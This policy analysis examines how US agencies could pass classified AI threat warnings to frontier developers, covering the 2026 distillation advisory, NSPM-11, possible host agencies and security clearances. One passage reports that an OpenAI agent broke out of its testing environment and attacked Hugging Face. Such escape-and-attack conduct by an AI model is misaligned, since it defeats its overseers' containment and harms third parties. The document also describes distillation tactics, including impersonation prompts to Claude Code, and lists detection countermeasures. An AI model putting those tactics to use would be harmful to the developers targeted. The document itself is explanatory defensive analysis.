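Executive Order 13526 lets the head of an agency, or an official the head designates, give classified information to people who are not eligible for it in an emergency, to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Rules from the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, require officials to disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, tell them which parts are secret, and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement. A government representative must keep custody of the material in all but the most extraordinary cases. The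 officials must report the disclosure to the agency that produced the information within 72 hours if the emergency permits, and within 30 days at the latest.

The information remains classified throughout, so the recipient cannot pass it on to her colleagues.

This exception would probably cover a plot to use an AI model against a power grid next week. The theft of model weights fits less well, because the harm would come later and depend on what the thief did with them. An agency head could argue that preventing the theft defends the homeland, a phrase the order does not define. Another directive requires intelligence agencies to warn intended victims of killing, serious injury or kidnapping, but it does not cover threats to a company's property.

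Outside emergencies, agencies can give people security clearance for a single occasion. In 2013 the FBI gave one-day clearances to scores of bank security officers and others and brought them to more than 40 field offices for a classified video conference on who was attacking bank websites, the FBI's Richard McFeely told Reuters. A briefing like this can help executives decide how seriously to take a threat. It is less useful to the people running the network, who are not in the room, and agencies must hold another meeting to share any later developments.

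### The distillation advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI used the most open form of warning for a threat aimed at frontier AI developers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), marked TLP:CLEAR, they accused six Chinese companies of systematically copying American models through distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The agencies objected to rivals doing it in bulk, through disguised accounts and against the developers' terms of use. They said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in millions of requests since at least late 2024.

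The main allegations are below. The details for Z.AI come from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*.

| Company | Period | US models targeted | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, writing and multi-step tasks, for its R1 and V3 models |
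| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Eighteen, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok Code Fast-1 | Software engineering and mathematics, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, other Claude models and several Gemini models | Reasoning and software engineering, for its M2 model |
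| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models and five GPT-5 variants | Coding and multi-step tasks, for its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The companies reached the models through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where a request comes from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among staff, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one. DeepSeek asked models to write out their reasoning step by step, which is valuable for training because a new model can learn the method as well as the answer. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into responding as though it were a MiniMax product.

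The agencies told developers to look for signs of such campaigns, such as accounts that run continuously, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, and single subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole business. Groups of accounts may also act in coordination or suddenly change their identifying details. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists more signs from the advisory, including similar registration and payment details, and thousands to millions of queries on one topic.

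The agencies' first countermeasures are better identity checks and closer monitoring. Developers can also make the stolen answers less useful by shortening the reasoning, varying the style, or quietly moving a suspected account to a weaker model. They can add controlled noise to outputs, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. The agencies also want model developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare internet addresses, domains, query volumes and timing, because a campaign spread across many services may look harmless on each one.

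Quietly giving worse answers carries a risk for honest customers. A company testing a model thousands of times may look much like a distiller. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press (2026) that finding the culprits would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". The agencies asked developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's answers. That request did not cover ordinary heavy users, who, as SecureWorld notes, may now wonder whether they are getting the product they paid for.

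Publication let outsiders check the agencies' work, and parts of it look careless. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025. GPT-5 also could not have helped train the version of R1 that DeepSeek released in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and been imprecise about the dates. An engineer searching old logs for the campaign would still need to know which dates to trust. Far fewer people could have noticed the problem in a secret briefing.

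The claim that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns is harder to check. SecureWorld points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns, which is a stronger charge than awareness. If the agencies have intercepted messages that support even the claim of awareness, they would classify that kind of evidence.

### How late the advisory was

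The companies had described much of this activity long before the agencies did.

- **Late 2024.** DeepSeek's campaign was under way by this time, according to the advisory.
- **Early 2025.** OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was among the companies it had investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.
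- **February 2026.** OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks, with Google citing one of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. On 23 February, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
- **23 April 2026.** The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, saying the government had information about industrial-scale campaigns by entities based mainly in China. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major US response to the companies' complaints.
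- **June 2026.** Michael Kratsios, who heads that office, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.
- **8 September 2026.** The three agencies published the advisory.

If "late 2024" means October to December, the advisory appeared 20 to 23 months after the earliest activity it describes. It came 197 days after Anthropic's disclosure and 138 days after the White House memorandum. DeepSeek had released R1 more than a year and a half earlier, so the warning came too late to protect the outputs that went into R1. The material on Z.AI was newer, perhaps two or three months old.

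Nobody has said when the agencies learned of each campaign, so these figures do not show how long they withheld what they knew. The agencies may have learned of some campaigns from the companies. The clearest government delay is the 138 days after the April memorandum, when officials had already said publicly that they had information.

The agencies may have told developers more in private during those months. In the memorandum, the administration promised to share information with US AI companies, including "the tactics employed and actors involved", according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The agencies already had a way to do this, since CISA (2025) had published a playbook in January 2025 for the voluntary exchange of information on AI security incidents. If the agencies used such routes in the spring, the delay in the public warning did little harm to large developers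 and mainly affected smaller firms and the public. Otherwise, developers went without information that the agencies later judged safe to give to everyone.

### Whether secrecy was needed

The distillation case does little to support giving developers security clearances, because most of the useful evidence was in their own unclassified logs. Anthropic used the data attached to requests to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and it matched the timing of MiniMax's campaign to that company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, which required no security clearance.

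The advisory added details that were not in Anthropic's February account. It named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and described how StepFun spread its requests across pools of employee accounts. Those details could have come from secret collection or from other developers' records, but either way, the agencies decided they could make them public.

Legal uncertainty was a more visible obstacle than classification. Just Security, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law let competitors exchange. The article calls for guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission like their 2014 statement that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. In September the agencies urged companies to share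 more but, as SecureWorld observes, did not say who would organise it or which legal protections would apply, and a security clearance would not have settled either question.

Publishing everything also has drawbacks. The six companies can read the list of indicators and tell their staff to leave accounts idle at night to avoid detection. They adapt quickly, as MiniMax did when Anthropic released a new model during its campaign and it moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The agencies also say the distillers test the answers they receive for signs of tampering, and the advisory describes the kinds of tampering to expect.

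For this threat, the agencies could sensibly describe the general pattern in a public notice and put the specific addresses, reseller names and alarm thresholds in a TLP:AMBER notice to developers and cloud companies. Engineers could use both without clearances. The restricted notice could go out first, since the agencies would not have to decide on every public accusation before sending a list of suspicious addresses.

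Beyond defence, a public notice can also warn customers of the accused companies, give allies information to act on and support later sanctions. It also reaches many people who cannot use it. Two days after the advisory was published, WaterISAC, the information-sharing centre for water utilities, passed it to its members in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), while noting that it lay outside their usual concerns. Reaching these extra readers takes the agencies little effort, but drafting for such a wide audience may take time that developers do not have.

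Secret intelligence could still have helped. An agency with access to messages inside MiniMax might have learned which American model the company planned to target next, and through which reseller. No developer could have seen that plan in its own logs until the traffic began.

### What a usable secret tip looks like

Suppose the agency tells Anthropic's cleared head of security about that plan in a Top Secret briefing. The people who could stop the campaign are the engineers who write the detection software, the billing staff who see the payment cards, and the abuse team at a cloud provider. If none of them has a clearance, she can only ask them to be extra vigilant that week. If she orders them to block one obscure reseller without giving a reason, they will wonder how she knew, and MiniMax may wonder too.

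The agency could avoid much of this by splitting the tip in two. It would send the unclassified part straight to the engineers. For example, it could tell them to treat as suspect any new accounts that pay through a certain processor between 3 and 10 October, limit the reasoning those accounts receive, and call a named official with the results. This part would also include how confident the agency is, when the indicator expires, and whether the engineers may share the indicator with the cloud provider. The classified part, for one or two cleared people, would explain how the agency knows and which responses would expose the source.

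Most of the defensive value is in the unclassified part. The classified part matters when the company is considering an expensive step, such as postponing a launch or dropping a supplier, and its executives want more than an official's word. It also lets a cleared engineer tell the agency that a planned tear line is too vague to use, or that the company could detect the same accounts by another method without exposing the source.

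The agency must still give the company a believable way to have found the accounts by itself. It could hide the payment processor in a list of twenty that commercial security firms already distrust. This works for processors and internet addresses but not for people. If the secret is that a foreign service has recruited a particular employee, the company can hardly investigate twenty others as cover, so the agency has to tell someone there the name. The case for cleared staff is therefore much stronger when the threat is a spy inside the company than when it is distillation.

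## Choosing the agency and keeping the channel apart from other dealings

To warn an AI company that a foreign service has recruited one of the company's engineers, an intelligence official has to know whom to call, and someone at the company has to know which official to trust. In June 2026 President Trump gave much of this job to the NSA. But the NSA also tests AI companies' models, and it belongs to the Pentagon, which buys AI and has fought one leading developer in court.

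### What NSPM-11 orders

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. Most of it is about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster, but section 4(c) gave four officials 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure America's most advanced AI. The four were the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director. The NSA director was to work through the AI Security Center, the agency's office for securing AI systems and working with AI companies.

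The only specific threat in section 4(c) is distillation. The partnerships "may include":

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint red-team exercises, in which friendly testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
- help with vetting staff
- joint security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like the support that defence contractors receive.

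The officials had to develop partnerships, but everything on the list is optional. If the NSA ran one red-team exercise with one developer, it would arguably have complied without passing on any intelligence. Section 4(c) also doesn't mention security clearances, secure networks or secure rooms for company staff. Help with vetting might give a company more reason to trust an engineer, but it would not give her access to classified information.

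Section 4(e) requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States. Anthropic had asked for this in 2025. Mitch and colleagues, in a RAND study, and Nevo, in an essay, also wanted more collection on foreign plans against American developers, which would matter more to a company's head of security. Section 4(e) does not mention such plans, but Trump may have covered them elsewhere, since NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, due by 3 September.

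NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum, whose fact sheet had promised developers information about threats. Trump's replacement includes a deadline and a responsible office, neither of which was publicly specified for the earlier promise, but it leaves the sharing to the agencies' discretion.

### What the agencies have delivered

Public reporting does not make clear whether the agencies met the October deadline or, if they did, which companies they partnered with. Section 4(c) does not require them to announce a partnership, and a company might prefer to keep one quiet. One of the four responsible officials also changed before the deadline, when Jay Clayton became Director of National Intelligence in August.

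The distillation advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September fits the order, because it came out within the 120 days and covers the one threat that section 4(c) names. But the advisory is public, and the agencies did not need a partnership to write it.

An episode in early December 2026 looks more like an exchange. The NSA announced that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical way to attack mathematical problems used in encryption, which nobody could yet use in practice. After consulting the companies, the NSA said in a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director that AI did not yet pose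 an immediate and widespread threat to cryptography. It also sent detailed advice to the agencies that run national security systems, telling them to isolate and monitor any systems they could not fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something," and added that he could not yet give all the details. He did not say who had briefed the company or whether the briefing was classified.

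So AI companies will bring sensitive findings to the NSA, and the agency can turn them into public advice. This is a good sign for a classified channel, but a limited one, because the findings were about mathematics rather than a hostile state, and most of the information known to have been shared went from the companies to the government. Neither report connects the episode to NSPM-11.

### The possible hosts

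At least seven bodies could run a channel or part of one.

| Possible host | Present role | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Center (NSA) | Partnerships under NSPM-11 | Close to the people who collect the secrets | Also helps test and deploy the companies' models |
| CISA | Cyber defence of civilian government and infrastructure | Contacts in all 16 infrastructure sectors | Has lost about a third of its staff |
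| FBI | Investigates hacking and espionage | Can act against a suspect in the United States | May have to investigate the company |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Coordinates the intelligence agencies | Can call on all of them | Better suited to coordination than daily contact with companies |
| CAISI | Tests models under voluntary agreements | Developers already work with it | Collects no intelligence and has an uncertain future |
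| Gold Eagle (Treasury) | Coordinates the repair of software flaws | Brings AI firms and infrastructure operators together | Deals with flaws rather than attackers |
| AI-ISAC | Proposed in the 2025 AI Action Plan | Could reach many firms quickly | Has no secrets of its own |

**AI Security Center.** The NSA has one of the government's strongest pools of technical cyber talent, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. The AI Security Center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already works with defence contractors. If the NSA intercepts a message about a planned theft, its own officials can write the tear line and call the company, whereas any other host would first need the NSA's permission. This advantage is smaller when the intelligence comes from a CIA informant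 or an FBI investigation, because the NSA would then need permission from that agency.

The public does not know how many people the Center can spare for this. According to Horizon, the Center also works with CAISI on evaluating models and advises an NSA and Cyber Command group on deploying commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. The same small pool of experts may therefore have to warn a developer, test its model and advise the military on using it.

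**CISA.** On paper, CISA would be a natural host for the unclassified half of a channel. It publishes alerts, knows the infrastructure operators, and has a group for working with AI companies on cyber defence, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative's AI initiative. But according to Horizon, it has lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director by June 2026. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source said the cuts had made it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with, and that the remaining employees did not seem as free as before to work with industry or coordinate across agencies.

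CISA has started to rebuild its ties with industry. In July 2026 it set up ANCHOR-CI, a system of councils through which infrastructure owners and government exchange information and advice (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). The framework will run for two years unless the Homeland Security secretary extends it. AI is not its own sector, so developers would probably have to take part through a related one, such as information technology.

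**FBI.** The FBI is the obvious contact when the threat is a person in the United States. OpenAI went to the FBI about the recorder in its conference room. But the FBI is not one of the agencies responsible under section 4(c). GovExec (2026) lists it among the agencies told to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, but those relationships are meant to get the newest models to national security staff faster.

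A developer may also worry that what it tells the FBI will be used against it. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and other developers later disclosed similar break-outs. In Executive Order 14409, signed three days before NSPM-11, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. A company that discovers one of its agents on someone else's network might consult its lawyers before telling the FBI, even if the evidence would help the Bureau recognise an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

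**The Director of National Intelligence's office** is better placed to settle disputes between agencies than to run the channel. If the CIA refused to release a warning that the NSA wanted to pass on, the Director could press for a version that companies could use. The office also sets collection priorities, so it could put the companies' questions to the agencies.

Unlike the intelligence agencies, **CAISI** works with developers from within a civilian department, the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The agreements allow testing in classified settings with evaluators from other agencies. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. But it does not collect intelligence, so it could only relay what others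 gave it. NSPM-11 does not mention the Commerce Department, and Horizon reports speculation that some of CAISI's evaluation work may move elsewhere.

**Gold Eagle** is a clearinghouse required by section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It is meant to coordinate repairs and stop several teams from scanning for the same flaw. Trump gave the Treasury 30 days, until 2 July, to form it in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and infrastructure operators, and in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The White House announced it on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline.

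The White House declined to name the participating companies, Gold reported. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said they included developers of open-source AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, but he did not name those either. The Treasury is new to AI and took a leading part only after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in spring 2026 with its ability to find software flaws. However, one Treasury office has long shared cyber threat information with banks.

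Gold Eagle would be poorly suited to secret briefings, because volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software and can't fix a flaw they aren't allowed to hear about. But Gold Eagle could be useful for distributing tear lines. If the NSA learned from a secret source that a foreign service was exploiting a flaw, it could report the flaw to the clearinghouse along with many others, without mentioning the service.

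**AI-ISAC.** An industry-run centre could give companies more control over their own reports, but it could share secret intelligence only if an agency supplied the intelligence and cleared people to receive it. Several options were still open when CISA's Nick Andersen described the draft memo to Cybersecurity Dive, and it is unclear whether the memo has left the agencies since. None of the three bodies the Action Plan made responsible is in a strong position. CISA is short of staff, CAISI's future is in doubt, and the National Cyber Director has a few dozen staff.

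Another option is to create a new body, such as the AI threat fusion center that *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for. In other fields, fusion centers bring together people from several agencies to pool what they know. An AI fusion center could spare companies from repeating themselves to each agency, but it would still depend on the existing agencies for secrets and experienced staff.

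No single agency has everything the channel needs. The RAND study advises naming one main contact, but the work could still be divided. The AI Security Center could take the companies' calls and deliver secret warnings, the FBI could handle suspected spies, and CISA or an AI-ISAC could share the unclassified results. Companies would need to know in advance which of their calls the Center would pass to the FBI.

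### Intelligence agency or civilian leadership

The public argument over which agency should lead has mostly been about testing models rather than warning companies. Under section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the NSA director decides which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those above a classified threshold of cyber capability. According to Horizon, OpenAI and others in the industry want a civilian agency to do the evaluations and have pushed for CAISI to keep its role. OpenAI is unlikely to hold this position because it doesn't know the NSA well, since its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director.

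The companies' 2025 proposals had divided in the same way. OpenAI favoured a civilian point of contact, and Anthropic favoured direct contact with the intelligence agencies. The White House has come closer to Anthropic's design for threat sharing, and has also given the NSA a leading role in testing. In August 2026 a top official said that the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing programme.

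One objection to NSA leadership is that the agency both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, sometimes through unfixed software flaws, and these missions can conflict. A developer whose model discovers such a flaw cannot be sure that the NSA will want it fixed quickly. The government has procedures for weighing disclosure against secrecy, but the developer doesn't take part in them. A company close to the NSA may also lose foreign customers, who may suspect that the agency can see what they type into a model, regardless of the contract's terms.

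These objections are stronger when a company gives the NSA something, such as a new flaw, an unreleased model or customer records, than when the NSA gives the company a warning. CAISI could not have discovered that a foreign intelligence service had bribed an engineer, and passing the NSA's warning through CAISI would add a step and let more people know the secret. It could therefore be reasonable to have civilians run the testing and the NSA deliver the warnings.

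### The House intelligence bill

Congress could give the arrangement a firmer legal basis. In summer 2026 the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence approved its version of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets policy for the intelligence agencies. According to Executive Gov, the bill would write the AI Security Center into law, expand it, and strengthen "governmentwide information sharing" on AI threats, safety and security. It would also fund more use of frontier models in intelligence collection and cyber operations, and create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community.

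A law would give companies more certainty. They may not want to build secure rooms and get staff cleared for an office that the next president can close, and Trump has shown with Biden's memorandum how easily a president can undo such plans. But committee approval is an early step. Both chambers have to pass the same text before a president can sign it, and provisions often change before then.

The word "governmentwide" is also a reason for caution, because better sharing between the NSA and the Treasury would not by itself get a warning to OpenAI. A law meant to create a classified channel would have to authorise or require sharing with companies. The same bill would have the government buy more models from the industry, which would increase both the help agencies could offer developers and the business they do with them.

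### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Two White House initiatives in autumn 2026 drew more attention than NSPM-11 but have less to do with secret warnings. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes it as voluntary and self-policing, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could improve security at the companies, and an auditor might notice that a company had ignored a warning, but they do not provide the warnings.

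On 4 October, the day after the NSPM-11 deadline, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that it is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI firms, infrastructure organisations and civil society. Clayton leads it with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

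Clayton said the group had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, a deadline of 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The group's charter includes a review of how the government receives reports of breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal. At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The group also discussed how to get infrastructure operators to report attacks and flaws without fear of legal consequences.

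From what the administration has disclosed, the task force has concentrated on information that companies would give the government or each other, but it could still help with secret warnings. Clayton, who heads it, is well placed to make reluctant agencies share. As Director of National Intelligence, he is one of the officials responsible for the NSPM-11 partnerships, and as head of the task force he answers to the president and his chief of staff. Geller reported that CISA is not in the group, which makes the unclassified half of the job harder.

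The choice of leaders also brings together different government roles. Clayton's agencies collect intelligence, Michael's department buys models, and Ferguson's commission can take companies to court over competition and consumer protection. Coordination may spare a company from answering the same question four times, but it also makes it easier for a quarrel with one official to affect the company's dealings with the others.

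### When the source of warnings is also an opponent

Anthropic has already had such a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the office best placed to protect Anthropic from foreign spies was in the same department that treated the company as a danger to military systems.

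Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 requires the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts, including subcontracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or materially change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the target as companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, and notes that observers largely see the clause as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle.

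The Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence are therefore responsible for ending contracts with companies that defy the policy and for forming security partnerships with willing ones. A company could fall into both groups.

Section 3(b) allows for this by letting agency heads grant exceptions of up to one year where a relationship is necessary for national security, and it lists "threat intelligence sharing" among the grounds. Within 30 days, the agency head must personally report each exception in writing to the president's assistants for national security and for science and technology. So even a company that loses its military sales could keep exchanging warnings with the agencies.

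Listing threat intelligence among the exceptions makes sense for the government as well as the company. A hostile state that stole Claude's weights would have a powerful model whether or not the Pentagon was a customer, so punishing Anthropic by withholding warnings would mainly help whoever was trying to steal them.

But an exception is weaker protection than a rule that threat sharing continues regardless. Agencies do not have to grant one, and it lasts a year at most, with no mention of renewal. A company that needed one would depend on the goodwill of an official who had just ended its contracts. A company may not need an exception if the NSA warns it for free and without a contract, because section 3(b) would have nothing to end. But companies usually get permission to hold classified material because a government contract requires it, so losing the contract could also remove the practical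 basis for the channel.

A dispute could also damage the channel without ending it. Suppose Anthropic tells the NSA that an intruder reached one of its servers. Officials elsewhere in the Pentagon might cite the report as evidence that the company is a risky supplier. Anthropic's lawyers would foresee this and might advise it to report less, or later. The company would also have doubts about warnings from the government. If the Pentagon told it during a lawsuit that a particular engineer was a security risk, its executives would have to consider whether the tip was honest, probably without seeing the evidence.

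Anthropic's later conduct suggests that cooperation can survive a dispute. In December, two days after announcing its own discovery, it joined OpenAI, Google and others in supporting the government's advice on encryption. But encryption protects everybody, and supporting public advice requires little of a company. Reporting a break-in to an agency inside the department Anthropic has sued would be a harder test of cooperation.

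### What "voluntary" means

Both presidential directives describe cooperation as voluntary. Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary clearinghouse and a voluntary testing framework, and its section on testing rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence for new models. NSPM-11 refers to "willing" companies, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the partnerships as something the memorandum "offers". Neither directive penalises companies for declining.

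A company considering the offer will also look at what else the government can do to it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, according to Horizon. Gold mentions an export-control ban on Anthropic, apparently the same measure, which the government eventually lifted. Gold also mentions a White House request that OpenAI limit the release of its latest model. Companies would notice these steps even if no official connected them to threat sharing. An executive who will soon need permission to sell abroad may find it hard to turn down an NSA partnership.

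The word "willing" also describes only the companies. The agencies choose their partners, and NSPM-11 sets no criteria for the choice. A willing developer could still hear nothing from them because it is small, they are short of staff or an official dislikes it. It could not enforce section 4(c) in court, since the memorandum expressly creates no rights against the government.

Still, a company that chooses to take part is more likely to send useful reports, and to ask questions when a warning is unclear, than one complying with an order. It can also leave if agencies misuse what it tells them, which gives them a reason to handle the information properly.

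That works only if companies can leave the channel without being penalized. The agencies could put in writing that joining, declining or quitting has no effect on contracts, export permissions or the speed of testing. They could keep the officials who handle warnings separate from those who negotiate purchases, and bar the use of a company's threat reports in contract disputes, with exceptions for crimes and immediate dangers. If threat sharing had its own fixed term, independent of any sale, it could also continue during a lawsuit. The published text of NSPM-11 contains none of these protections, but it does not prevent the NSA from including them in its agreements.

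## Getting company staff and premises cleared

An agency that has agreed to warn a developer needs someone at the company who may lawfully hear the warning and a cleared room to deliver it in. Anthropic and Nevo both asked for faster clearances but didn't specify which part of the process should speed up. More than half of the average wait for a Top Secret clearance now comes after the background investigation has ended. Faster processing would not help many of the people who build frontier models, because they are not US citizens.

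### From sponsor to clearance

A person can apply for a clearance only if a federal agency, or a contractor that already holds a facility clearance, sponsors them. The sponsor must explain why the person's work requires classified information and at what level. For example, the NSA might state that a developer's head of security needs Top Secret access to receive reports on foreign hacking units.

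The applicant then completes Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and criminal record. Many of the questions go back seven or ten years. Careless paperwork causes delays. In early 2026, about 3.4% of applications were sent back at the first step, which delayed them by an average of 12.5 days each, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers.

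The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most of the government's background checks, then verifies the answers. For a Secret clearance, its investigators rely largely on records. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know her, such as relatives, neighbours and former colleagues. An adjudicator then weighs the results against 13 national guidelines covering matters such as foreign influence, finances and drug use. Adjudicators are supposed to judge the whole person, so a debt or a cousin abroad does not necessarily disqualify an applicant.

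An applicant who is granted a clearance signs a non-disclosure agreement that binds her for life and restricts what she may say in public. To see sensitive compartmented information, the most tightly held intelligence, she needs separate approval from an intelligence agency, which may require a polygraph.

The government keeps checking employees after clearing them. Continuous vetting, the automated monitoring of criminal, financial and other records, has largely replaced reinvestigation every five years or so. It covers roughly 984,000 people in industry, according to ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances. An open alert can stop a cleared employee from moving to a new contract or programme, and contractors complain that DCSA gives them no deadline for resolving one. Alerts that needed further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to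 the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform.

### Times and costs

DCSA's latest averages for first-time applicants from industry, which ClearanceJobs reported from a meeting of a government and industry advisory committee, are as follows.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
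|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| **Total** | **197 days** | **243 days** |

Another official source, the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026), reports much better figures: 44 days for Secret investigations and 57 for Top Secret, the fastest in over a decade. But those figures cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. Government-wide totals also include large numbers of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) notes, so they are a poor guide for company staff.

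DCSA has also changed how it calculates processing times. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports that DCSA's figures for industry earlier in 2026 were 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, but those were averages for the fastest 90% of cases. The new figures include all cases, so the rise from 227 to 243 days does not prove that the process got slower.

The underlying data are also unreliable. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* found that the council had changed one quarter's figure for Secret clearances from 104 days to 92 without mentioning it. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a December 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that 86% of agencies' timeliness data were inaccurate and a third of the data were off by more than 20%.

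GAO found that agencies had missed their goals for nearly all phases of the clearance process, and that Top Secret clearances took longer and longer between fiscal 2022 and 2025. As of early 2025, the fastest 90% of them took 206 days on average against a goal of 114, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. Investigations have sped up considerably since then, but the number of pending cases grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the quarter that ended in June.

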